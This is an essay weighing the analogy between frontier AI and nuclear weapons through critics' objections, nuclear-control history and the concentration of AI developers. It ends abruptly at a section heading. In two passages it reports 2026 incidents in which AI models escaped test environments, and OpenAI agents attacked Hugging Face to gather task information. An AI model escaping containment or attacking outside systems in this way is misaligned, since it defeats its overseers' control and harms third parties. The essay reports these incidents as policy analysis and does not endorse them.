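# The Case That Frontier AI Resembles Nuclear Weapons More Than Critics Allow

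## What the comparison says and what its critics object to

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. The people who build these models and the officials who worry about them often compare them with nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, date the rise of the comparison to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. By 2025 the comparison had reached the American cabinet. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes Energy Secretary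 Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Many specialists think the comparison between frontier AI and nuclear weapons is misleading. They argue that AI is diffuse, commercial, intangible and useful for almost everything, while a bomb is none of these. Judging that objection requires some knowledge of how people make each.

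### How a bomb and a model get made

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission sets off two more, about 10²⁴ nuclei have split after eighty rounds, each lasting about a hundred-millionth of a second. That is about half a kilogram of uranium, and it releases as much energy as roughly 8,000 tonnes of TNT.

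Very few substances can sustain an explosive chain reaction. These fissile materials are mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that carries the reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and about 1% heavier. An enrichment plant uses that difference in mass to separate the two, typically by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Power reactors mostly run on fuel of 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers want something near 90%. Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Building and running these plants is the hard part of making a bomb. A simple uranium weapon is so easy to design by comparison that the United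 States dropped its first one on Hiroshima without a full test.

A frontier model starts as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers feed it text, have it predict the next fragment of a word, measure the error and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on feedback and on tasks with checkable answers. Training requires compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A frontier training run can use tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months.

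Training produces a file of model weights, the final values of the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

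### Four senses of one sentence

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may mean that AI could kill on a comparable scale. They may instead be comparing chips, or sometimes the models themselves, to enriched uranium. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that people could turn into weapons, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site. The comparison can also be to the programme that produced the bomb, which concentrated money, scientists and state power, or to the strategic situation that the bomb created, in which rivals race, fear each other's lead and cannot safely attack. Writers easily shift between these meanings. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, which examines how apt the analogy is, moves in one sentence from the Manhattan Project to the brief American monopoly to Cold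 War deterrence theory.

Sliding between senses of the comparison matters because a likeness in one sense can fail in another. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that builders cannot do without them and few can supply them. It does not follow that withholding chips would stop the spread of models as withholding uranium stops the spread of bombs. A bomb contains its fissile material, so a hundred bombs need a hundred times as much of it, and a state that hands one to an ally has one fewer. A trained model does not contain the chips that trained it, so a thief can copy the weights without spending anything on training, and the owner still has the original. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that even researchers who favour controls on chips grant that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The likeness between chips and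 uranium may therefore help identify who can build a frontier model, but it is much less useful for identifying who can end up with one.

### The objections

Each objection below is a disanalogy, a difference between AI and nuclear weapons that weakens a conclusion drawn from their likeness. The most common is that states developed nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private firms develop AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. They infer that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how, and that proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, firms or groups, will be far harder to slow. Participants in a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) drew the same contrast between state control and commercial research. The contrast is real,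 but the count proves less than it seems to, because "notable" is a much wider class than "frontier". Firms could have built 51 notable models even if very few of them were able to build the best ones.

A second objection is that AI has no clear line between civil and military use. Klyman and Piliero think nuclear nonproliferation was feasible largely because nuclear work does have one. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and the United States has written that bargain into nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries. By contrast, the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), credited to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, goes further, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology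 and not a weapon, though armed forces will use it in weapons and, more often, in decision support.

The critics overstate how cleanly civilian and military nuclear technology can be separated. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can keep enriching it to bomb grade, and France reprocesses spent fuel commercially. AI Frontiers itself describes arguments over nuclear power as deeply entangled with fears about nuclear weapons. Nuclear technology does have a threshold that inspectors can measure, the level of enrichment, and states agreed to treat it as a dividing line. AI lacks a comparable threshold. This difference is serious, but smaller than it would be if nuclear technology had a natural civil-military boundary.

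AI Frontiers' second argument concerns excludable inputs, which are things a technology needs and whose holders can keep from others. The article describes the nonproliferation regime, with the IAEA as its central pillar, as in essence an export cartel in nuclear materials, and a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. Chips are the closest thing AI has to such an input. The article concedes that a few companies dominate the chip supply, but argues that smuggling, Chinese competition and more efficient algorithms will erode the advantage. It adds that a first bomb transforms a state's position immediately, while AI gains strategic value gradually. It allows that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

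Another criticism concerns the politics of control. "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, repeats the points about private developers, breadth of use and materials that inspectors can track, and adds that AI has had no Hiroshima. (Minval carried the essay in Russian, and Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* summarised it in Romanian.) In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, which alarmed Washington. The essay argues that these incidents are too remote from ordinary life, and have so far done too little damage, to sustain political pressure for lasting oversight.

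The same essay's most original contribution is its attack on the nuclear half of the comparison. It argues that the IAEA deserves less credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than people who want an IAEA for AI assume. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today, but the essay attributes much of that result to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under heavy American pressure, combined with security guarantees and market access. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland balked at the expense, Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa built six warheads before it dismantled them. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to get the bomb, and did. The absence of nuclear war also owed a good deal to luck. During the Cuban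 missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

This history weakens the case for treating the nuclear order as a finished template, but it does not show that the two technologies are unlike. If anything, it makes them look more alike. Critics usually object that AI lacks the physical controls that contained nuclear weapons, but on this account much of that containment came from pressure, cost, force and luck.

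Gibbons, in her article for the security site War on the Rocks, is the most selective of the critics. She accepts that the comparison captures the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to vast harm. But she argues that the president faces stronger checks. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors. She finds a similar gap in what the Pentagon calls surety, the assurance that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. Armies guard their warheads, while AI companies make money by distributing their product quickly and widely. Her example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke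 out of a sealed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task.

Both of the differences Gibbons identifies are institutional. A legislature could set limits on release decisions, and a company could guard its weights much more closely than it does. Gibbons wants similar measures: oversight that binds every developer, stricter test environments and, if necessary, delayed releases. Her argument is therefore compatible with the view that the technologies are very alike but that societies have so far handled them quite differently.

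The other critics draw different lessons. Klyman and Piliero argue that governments should restrain behaviour where they cannot contain a technology. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi to renounce cyber theft of intellectual property, and the Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea. AI Frontiers prefers standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that domestic governance is the more urgent job for AI, as it was for nuclear weapons.

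### The defenders

Defenders of the comparison seldom claim that AI is a bomb. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, objects to comparing AI with electrification or the Industrial Revolution. He compares it with nuclear weapons instead because of its systemic risks, its need for coordination, and an early period marked by brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. All of these except the systemic risks are political and economic conditions rather than capabilities of the technology, so pointing out that AI is a general-purpose technology does not rebut most of his case.

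Much the same holds for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the most developed strategic version of the comparison. They adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could strike first and survive, into what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz summarises the idea, rival states can attack the infrastructure that advanced AI depends on, and this shared vulnerability could deter any one of them from unilaterally seeking dominance through superintelligence. The strategy also involves keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and strengthening American competitiveness. This kind of deterrence requires states to fear a rival's lead enough to attack over it, and to have something to attack, but it does not require AI to explode.

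Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* also uses the comparison in its strategic sense, but reaches a gloomier conclusion, that AI competition is less stable than the mature Cold War was. In 1953 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, likened the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Kluth thinks that picture is too hopeful for AI, because rivals who meet repeatedly can settle into stable deterrence. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where either can raise the odds of a fire that neither wants.

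Critics and defenders are often talking about different things. The critics' strongest arguments concern the material and the use of the technology, while the defenders' concern the strategic situation. They disagree less than one might expect about the scale of harm. Klyman and Piliero list catastrophic risk as something the two technologies share, and *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), mainly disputes the form the harm would take. It finds AI closer to nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war, than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack.

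### What a review of 43 works found

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, systematically reviewed this literature. She searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that joined AI to nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. Works had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that made no recommendations, barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 fall into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

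The similarities these authors cite most often are transformative potential, dual use (the capacity for both benefit and harm), origins in scientific breakthroughs and strategic importance. Many base the comparison on the scale of possible harm. The differences include AI's basis in software, the speed of its progress, the leading role of private industry, the difficulty of verification (checking from outside whether a party keeps to an agreed limit) and the lack of any consensus on risk like the one that followed Hiroshima.

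Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely similar. Analysts can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to say exactly where AI differs. They can also draw warnings from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed in part because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty could fail for the same reason. Comparable ideas for AI are also easier to discuss because serious people once proposed an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. Klyman and Piliero call the differences more significant than the similarities, but they still draw on nuclear history when they recommend that the United States and China share AI safety technology, as Americans shared coded locks for warheads with the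 Soviets.

Hatz shows persuasively that people can learn from nuclear history even if the critics are right about every difference. But if a use of the comparison does not require a close resemblance, its success is not evidence of one. Her selection rules also favour authors who thought the nuclear case worth studying, so the 43 works cannot serve as a poll on whether the comparison is sound. How far the critics are right is a separate question, and much of the answer depends on things one can measure.

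### Conceded and then dropped

Seven likenesses can be tested that way: how few actors can build each technology, how much it costs, whether it depends on large facilities, whether it depends on scarce inputs, how involved the state is, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and how its own scientists have behaved. Critics already acknowledge several of these. Gibbons grants that decisions are concentrated in a few hands, AI Frontiers grants that chip supply is concentrated, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay grants that the race for AI could shift the global balance of power.

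Critics understate a likeness when they concede it but give it no weight in their conclusions. The clearest case is Klyman and Piliero's treatment of scarce inputs. They write that a bomb and a large language model both require finite physical inputs, that without these "there can be no end product", and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of compute. They then say that the important similarities end there. They later call compute one aspect of AI that can be controlled, and accept that restrictions could limit who builds advanced models. Yet neither of the two lessons they draw, norms for state behaviour and risk assessments by companies, uses that control. Their reason is that software spreads once it exists. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could recall a model after its release, but it has little bearing on who will be able to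 build the next one.

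## Which period of nuclear history to compare

When Klyman and Piliero wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, ChatGPT was less than two years old. They were measuring it against agreements that the United States had spent decades negotiating. Other critics do something similar. The export cartel that AI Frontiers has in mind only began to form in 1974. The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval carried takes the tight control that states keep over nuclear weapons today as its standard. A defender of the comparison can reply with a short argument:

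1. Critics often set AI as it is now beside nuclear control as it stood after 1970, when the main treaty came into force.
2. The fair comparison is with nuclear technology at a similar age.
3. At that age nuclear technology also lacked agreed rules, inspection and a settled view of the danger.

If all three premises hold, the lack of rules and inspectors for AI is only a temporary difference from nuclear weapons. It depends on institutions, knowledge and politics, and it could disappear without either technology changing in its basic nature.

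The first premise is fair to much of the criticism, but some objections do not depend on dates. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* essay's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. That was as true in 1946 as it is now. The closest analog was Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with foreign governments, not the public. An argument from age therefore cannot answer this objection, though it can answer objections about institutions.

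People who want to copy nuclear institutions also tend to skip the early decades and borrow from the later part of nuclear history. Sam Altman of OpenAI often points to the IAEA, and Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed an agreement, modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would let only states with adequate domestic regulation hold powerful chips.

### From secrecy to inspection

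The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in 1938. Within about a year, Lise Meitner and Otto Robert Frisch had explained it, and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had seen that a chain reaction might yield both useful power and atomic bombs. The bomb came before civilian power. Ferguson (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the first nuclear power station opened only in 1951. AI has developed in the opposite order, with civilian use coming first, which complicates any comparison by age. Diplomats who discussed nuclear control in 1946 did not have to deal with an industry that already had millions of customers, as the AI industry does now.

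During the war, the method of control was secrecy. A few physicists tried to keep fission results out of the journals, and the American government then brought the whole subject under the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, and Theodore Hall, an American who joined it at 18, separately gave Moscow information about the plutonium bomb. The device that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely copied the one that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, recounts in Asterisk that an American intelligence report from earlier that year had given mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible.

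Toby Ord (2022), whose work Hatz reviews, argues from this that even if AI developers kept security as tight as at Los Alamos, their key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A leading team that had put off safety research until just before building a very powerful system would then have little time to do it.

The spying also weakens the claim that AI is unusual because it consists largely of information, since bomb designs were information too, and they leaked. But even with the design, the Soviets still had to build a reactor and produce plutonium, and they did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights already has the model, so the leak of 1945 is more like the theft of a training method than the theft of a finished system.

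The first serious attempt at international control came in 1946. In March a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a panel under David Lilienthal, reported that inspection alone would not be enough, because a state that ran its own enrichment plants could use them to make weapons. It proposed that an international body control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. In June Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen to present the plan at the United Nations, added two conditions. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working.

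The plan failed, and historians give several reasons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), again as Hatz reports, blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation RAND, stress the Soviet fear of American dominance. Robichaud offers a simpler explanation, that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He cites Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, who wrote four decades afterwards that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko had opposed the plan at the United Nations, so he had some reason to present its failure as inevitable, but if he was right, better drafting would not have saved it.

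For the next decade there was almost no international control, and the United States then encouraged the civilian technology to spread. Its Atoms for Peace program offered the technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was supposed to promote nuclear energy and also check that nobody diverted it to weapons. Robichaud thinks the trade in civilian technology sped up construction of the plants that make bomb fuel. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. In early 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a secret study that named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. Two of them, China and Israel, had it by then.

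Even the superpowers could not agree on inspecting each other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the difference between their positions on a ban on all nuclear tests was summed up by the number of on-site inspections each would allow per year. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer still allowed underground tests.

In 1965, negotiators began serious work on what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States signed it in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promised not to acquire weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

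Robichaud likens the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. It had no effective verification. France and China stayed out until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also declined to join. Controls were tightened mostly in response to alarming events. After India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, the main exporters listed items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and formed a suppliers' club to coordinate their rules. Inspectors still looked mainly at what governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while belonging to the treaty. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites in the about 140 countries that have volunteered for it.

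So the third premise is right about rules and inspection. Thirty years passed between the discovery of fission and the signing of the treaty, and almost sixty before inspectors got the wider powers of the Additional Protocol. But the premise is only half right about the danger. After August 1945 nobody could seriously doubt that one bomb could destroy a city, though people still disagreed about strategy. In 1957 Henry Kissinger was arguing that a nuclear war could be kept limited. According to Ferguson, academic theorists never accepted this, but NATO planners did in practice. AI researchers have a more basic disagreement about whether the worst harms are possible at all, which is closer to the position before Hiroshima.

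Nuclear control also had an early advantage, because seven months after Hiroshima the Acheson-Lilienthal group could name the materials and plants that an international authority would have to own. Governments failed to act on that list for political reasons. Robichaud suggests that computing power may play a similar role for AI, but adds that it is hard to tell from outside whether a cluster of chips is being used for good or harm. The argument from age shows that AI's lack of an inspectorate is normal for a young technology, but leaves open whether inspectors would know what to look for.

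### What year is it for AI?

The main objection is to the second premise. A comparison "at a similar age" needs a date in nuclear history that corresponds to AI today, and there is no agreement on one. Robichaud puts AI in the 1930s, when physicists could see the potential for harm without knowing what form it would take. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, which suggests a date around 1942. Kluth begins with Oppenheimer's 1953 comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Ferguson, in a single paper, likens the present both to the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and to the arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s.

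Proof of principle is an obvious event to use in matching AI to nuclear history, but the resulting date depends on which kind of AI has to be proved possible. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. If the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 was the equivalent, October 2026 corresponds to October 1946, when the Baruch Plan was still under discussion. But ChatGPT proved only that a general-purpose model could work. People who worry mainly about superintelligence would say that superintelligence has not yet been proved possible, so for them AI is still somewhere before 1942. Several of the historians in Hatz's review take a similar view and study the years from 1938 to 1945 because they expect much more powerful systems soon.

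Comparing first use in war gives a different answer, and probably places AI before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Ferguson cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, alongside Palantir's targeting system, in the 2026 war with Iran, where the Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Counting that as first use would place AI just after Hiroshima. But Ferguson himself thinks the reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance, and software that helps officers choose targets for ordinary missiles is very different from a weapon that destroys a city.

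Dating AI by the arrival of its first rival places it later in nuclear history. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly in August 1949. Ferguson thinks the United States had a similar monopoly in June 2026, because China had nothing to match Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Later in the same paper, he describes an American and Chinese "duopoly on advanced AI". Both descriptions are defensible, depending on what counts as a rival. If a rival only has to build strong general-purpose models, China became one some time ago and AI is already at the equivalent of the 1950s. If a rival has to match the single best model, the monopoly can end and begin again with every release, so 1949 may have no exact counterpart. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months.

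Every one of these dates falls before the NPT, and most fall before the IAEA, so their spread weakens the argument less than it might seem to. Counting from much earlier doesn't help the critics either. AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes it 70 years old. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and the same span from then ends in 1966, two years before states signed the NPT. A critic can get a later date by counting AI from Dartmouth and nuclear technology from fission, but that compares the start of one field with a breakthrough in the other.

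So a defender of the analogy can say that AI is young without knowing which year of nuclear history it corresponds to. The uncertainty matters much more to anyone who wants to predict what comes next. If AI is in 1942, the nuclear precedent puts the first use three years away and the treaty 28. If it is in 1963, the treaty is seven years away. There is also little reason to expect AI to move through these stages at the same speed. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while Anthropic's estimate for Mythos is six to 18 months. The treaty came into force nearly 25 years after Hiroshima, and AI may be changing too quickly to allow that much time.

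Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so the age of the technology did not produce it. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which leaders took seriously proposals that would normally have sounded naive. That period ended without an agreement, and governments had less room for bold ideas as the technology matured.

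Ferguson is more hopeful about timing. He acknowledges that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up, but he thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore exposed. The precedent of 1946 suggests otherwise, since the Soviet Union was also behind then and refused.

### A less flattering record

The argument so far has been that nuclear control started badly but eventually worked. The *Foreign Affairs* essay disputes that it eventually worked. As the previous section described, the essay argues that superpower pressure, expense, air strikes and luck achieved much of what people credit to treaties and inspectors. Libya gave up its programme under sustained American and British pressure. During the Cuban missile crisis, a U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to escort it home were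 carrying nuclear weapons.

Other specialists take a more favorable view. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits a "robust" regime with holding the number of nuclear states to nine. Robichaud falls between the two. He thinks the bomb stayed rare because most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. Protection from a superpower made the bomb less useful to them, while export controls, sanctions and the threat of force made it harder and riskier to pursue. Over time, going without it became normal. He also grants that a patient cheater could probably succeed, and that control did much less to restrain countries that already had the bomb. The superpowers were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended.

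Robichaud's version seems the most convincing, partly because it explains both the small number of nuclear states and the failure to stop those determined to build weapons. It does not imply that the success in limiting their number is permanent. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their arsenals, and Ferguson thinks the nonproliferation regime may be unravelling.

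If nuclear control was always partial and improvised, critics cannot cite AI's similar controls as proof that the two technologies are deeply different. But this likeness is fairly thin, because governments have struggled to control many things besides nuclear weapons. In the same paper, Ferguson also compares the AI race to the narcotics trade of the 1950s and 1960s.

The same record suggests that the nuclear success would be hard to repeat with AI. If alliances mattered more than inspectors, a similar inspection agency for AI might not be enough, and an equivalent to the alliances would be difficult to find. The United States could offer to defend an ally that gave up the bomb, because defence was a large part of why the ally wanted one. A country that wants frontier AI also wants faster growth and better medicine, which a military guarantee does not supply. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for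 Peace" (2024) proposes giving participating countries a share of AI's benefits and restricting other countries' access to essential inputs.

The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may be harder still to reproduce. Most members of the NPT see little military or political use for these weapons, so they give up little by promising not to acquire them. They would give up much more by promising to go without the most capable AI. Robichaud himself says that blocking all further AI development would be undesirable even if possible. He would prefer norms against releasing systems that people could clearly misuse or that could escape human control. These would restrict governments and companies less than the nuclear norm does, but someone would first have to establish which systems they covered.

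Robichaud finds the slow start encouraging in one respect, because governments can strengthen weak early rules after a warning, as they did after India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. But India's explosion killed nobody, and Iraq had not yet built a bomb when the war exposed its work, so governments had time to learn from both. The nuclear record gives no assurance that the incidents that warn governments about AI will do as little harm.

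## How few actors can build each technology

Governments had time to learn from India's test and Iraq's secret programme partly because so few countries were building bombs. Anyone who says AI is similarly concentrated has to specify whether they are counting the states that can build the technology, the organisations that can build it, or the people who decide what to do with it. These numbers can differ widely. If the only companies able to build it are ten rivals in one country, the industry is competitive but one state has a monopoly, and each chief executive may still decide alone what their company does.

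### Nine states, and many that stopped short

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967 and has never confirmed having one. India tested in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built six warheads but later gave them up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and traded them for economic and security assistance.

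Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared in 1963 and far fewer than could have built them. Of the eight likely newcomers in McNamara's secret study, four (Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany) never became nuclear powers. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more candidates, but only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa went on to acquire the bomb. Robichaud estimates in Asterisk that two dozen countries have some nuclear latency, meaning that they keep part of what a bomb programme needs as a hedge. On that estimate, about 33 states have the bomb or a head start towards one, and only about a quarter of them have built it. On his reading, most of the others chose not to build one.

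Counting organisations gives almost the same result as counting states for nuclear weapons, but not for AI. Every nuclear weapons programme belongs to a government. The United States has had two competing design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952, but both work for the federal government.

### Who is near the frontier in 2026

Without a rule for who counts as a frontier developer, a critic of the nuclear comparison can include every company that trains a model, and a defender can include only the top two. One possible rule uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Under this rule, a developer is at the frontier if its best model is within seven points, or about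 half a year of progress, of the best model anywhere. The table applies the rule to Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 |
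| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 19.4 |
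| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 |

Six developers fall within the band, four American and two Chinese. Widening it to 14 points, a full year of progress, adds four more, but all ten are still American or Chinese. Narrowing it to three points leaves only Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral, the leading European developer, is 20 points behind, or about 17 months at the current rate. Britain could arguably count as a third country because Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American.

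The number of companies within seven points depends on small differences in score. Most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points, and DeepSeek and Meta miss the cut by a third of a point. A single release can also change the number. Two days after the date of the table, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If no other company had improved, only OpenAI and Anthropic would have remained within seven points. But others did improve, and by 17 November Google was back in third place on a different index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports.

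The number of countries has changed much less. Under the same seven-point rule, two developers were at the frontier on Epoch's scores at the end of 2023 and one at the end of 2024, all of them American. By the end of August 2025 there were five, one of them Chinese. A year later there were the six in the table, still from only two countries. Over the same period Mistral, the one European contender, went from 8 points behind the best model to 14 and then to 20.

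No company keeps the lead for long, either. GPT-4 stayed on top of the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The record has passed from one developer to another 12 times, according to Globaia, a site that charts the same index. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

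Compute is distributed even more unevenly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, less than any of the biggest American cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. China's share is larger when computing power is counted by location instead of ownership. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France played marginal roles.

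These shares are a poor guide to capability. China has perhaps 5 to 15% of the compute but four of the ten developers within a year of the frontier. Luong (2026) credits the country's open approach in *Two Loops*, a paper published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge much less than foreign rivals, and she argues that the resulting wide use speeds up improvement. Within the United States, ownership of compute is more concentrated than AI development. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon, so the two leading developers depend on five companies, one of which is also a direct competitor.

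### Four months and forty-nine

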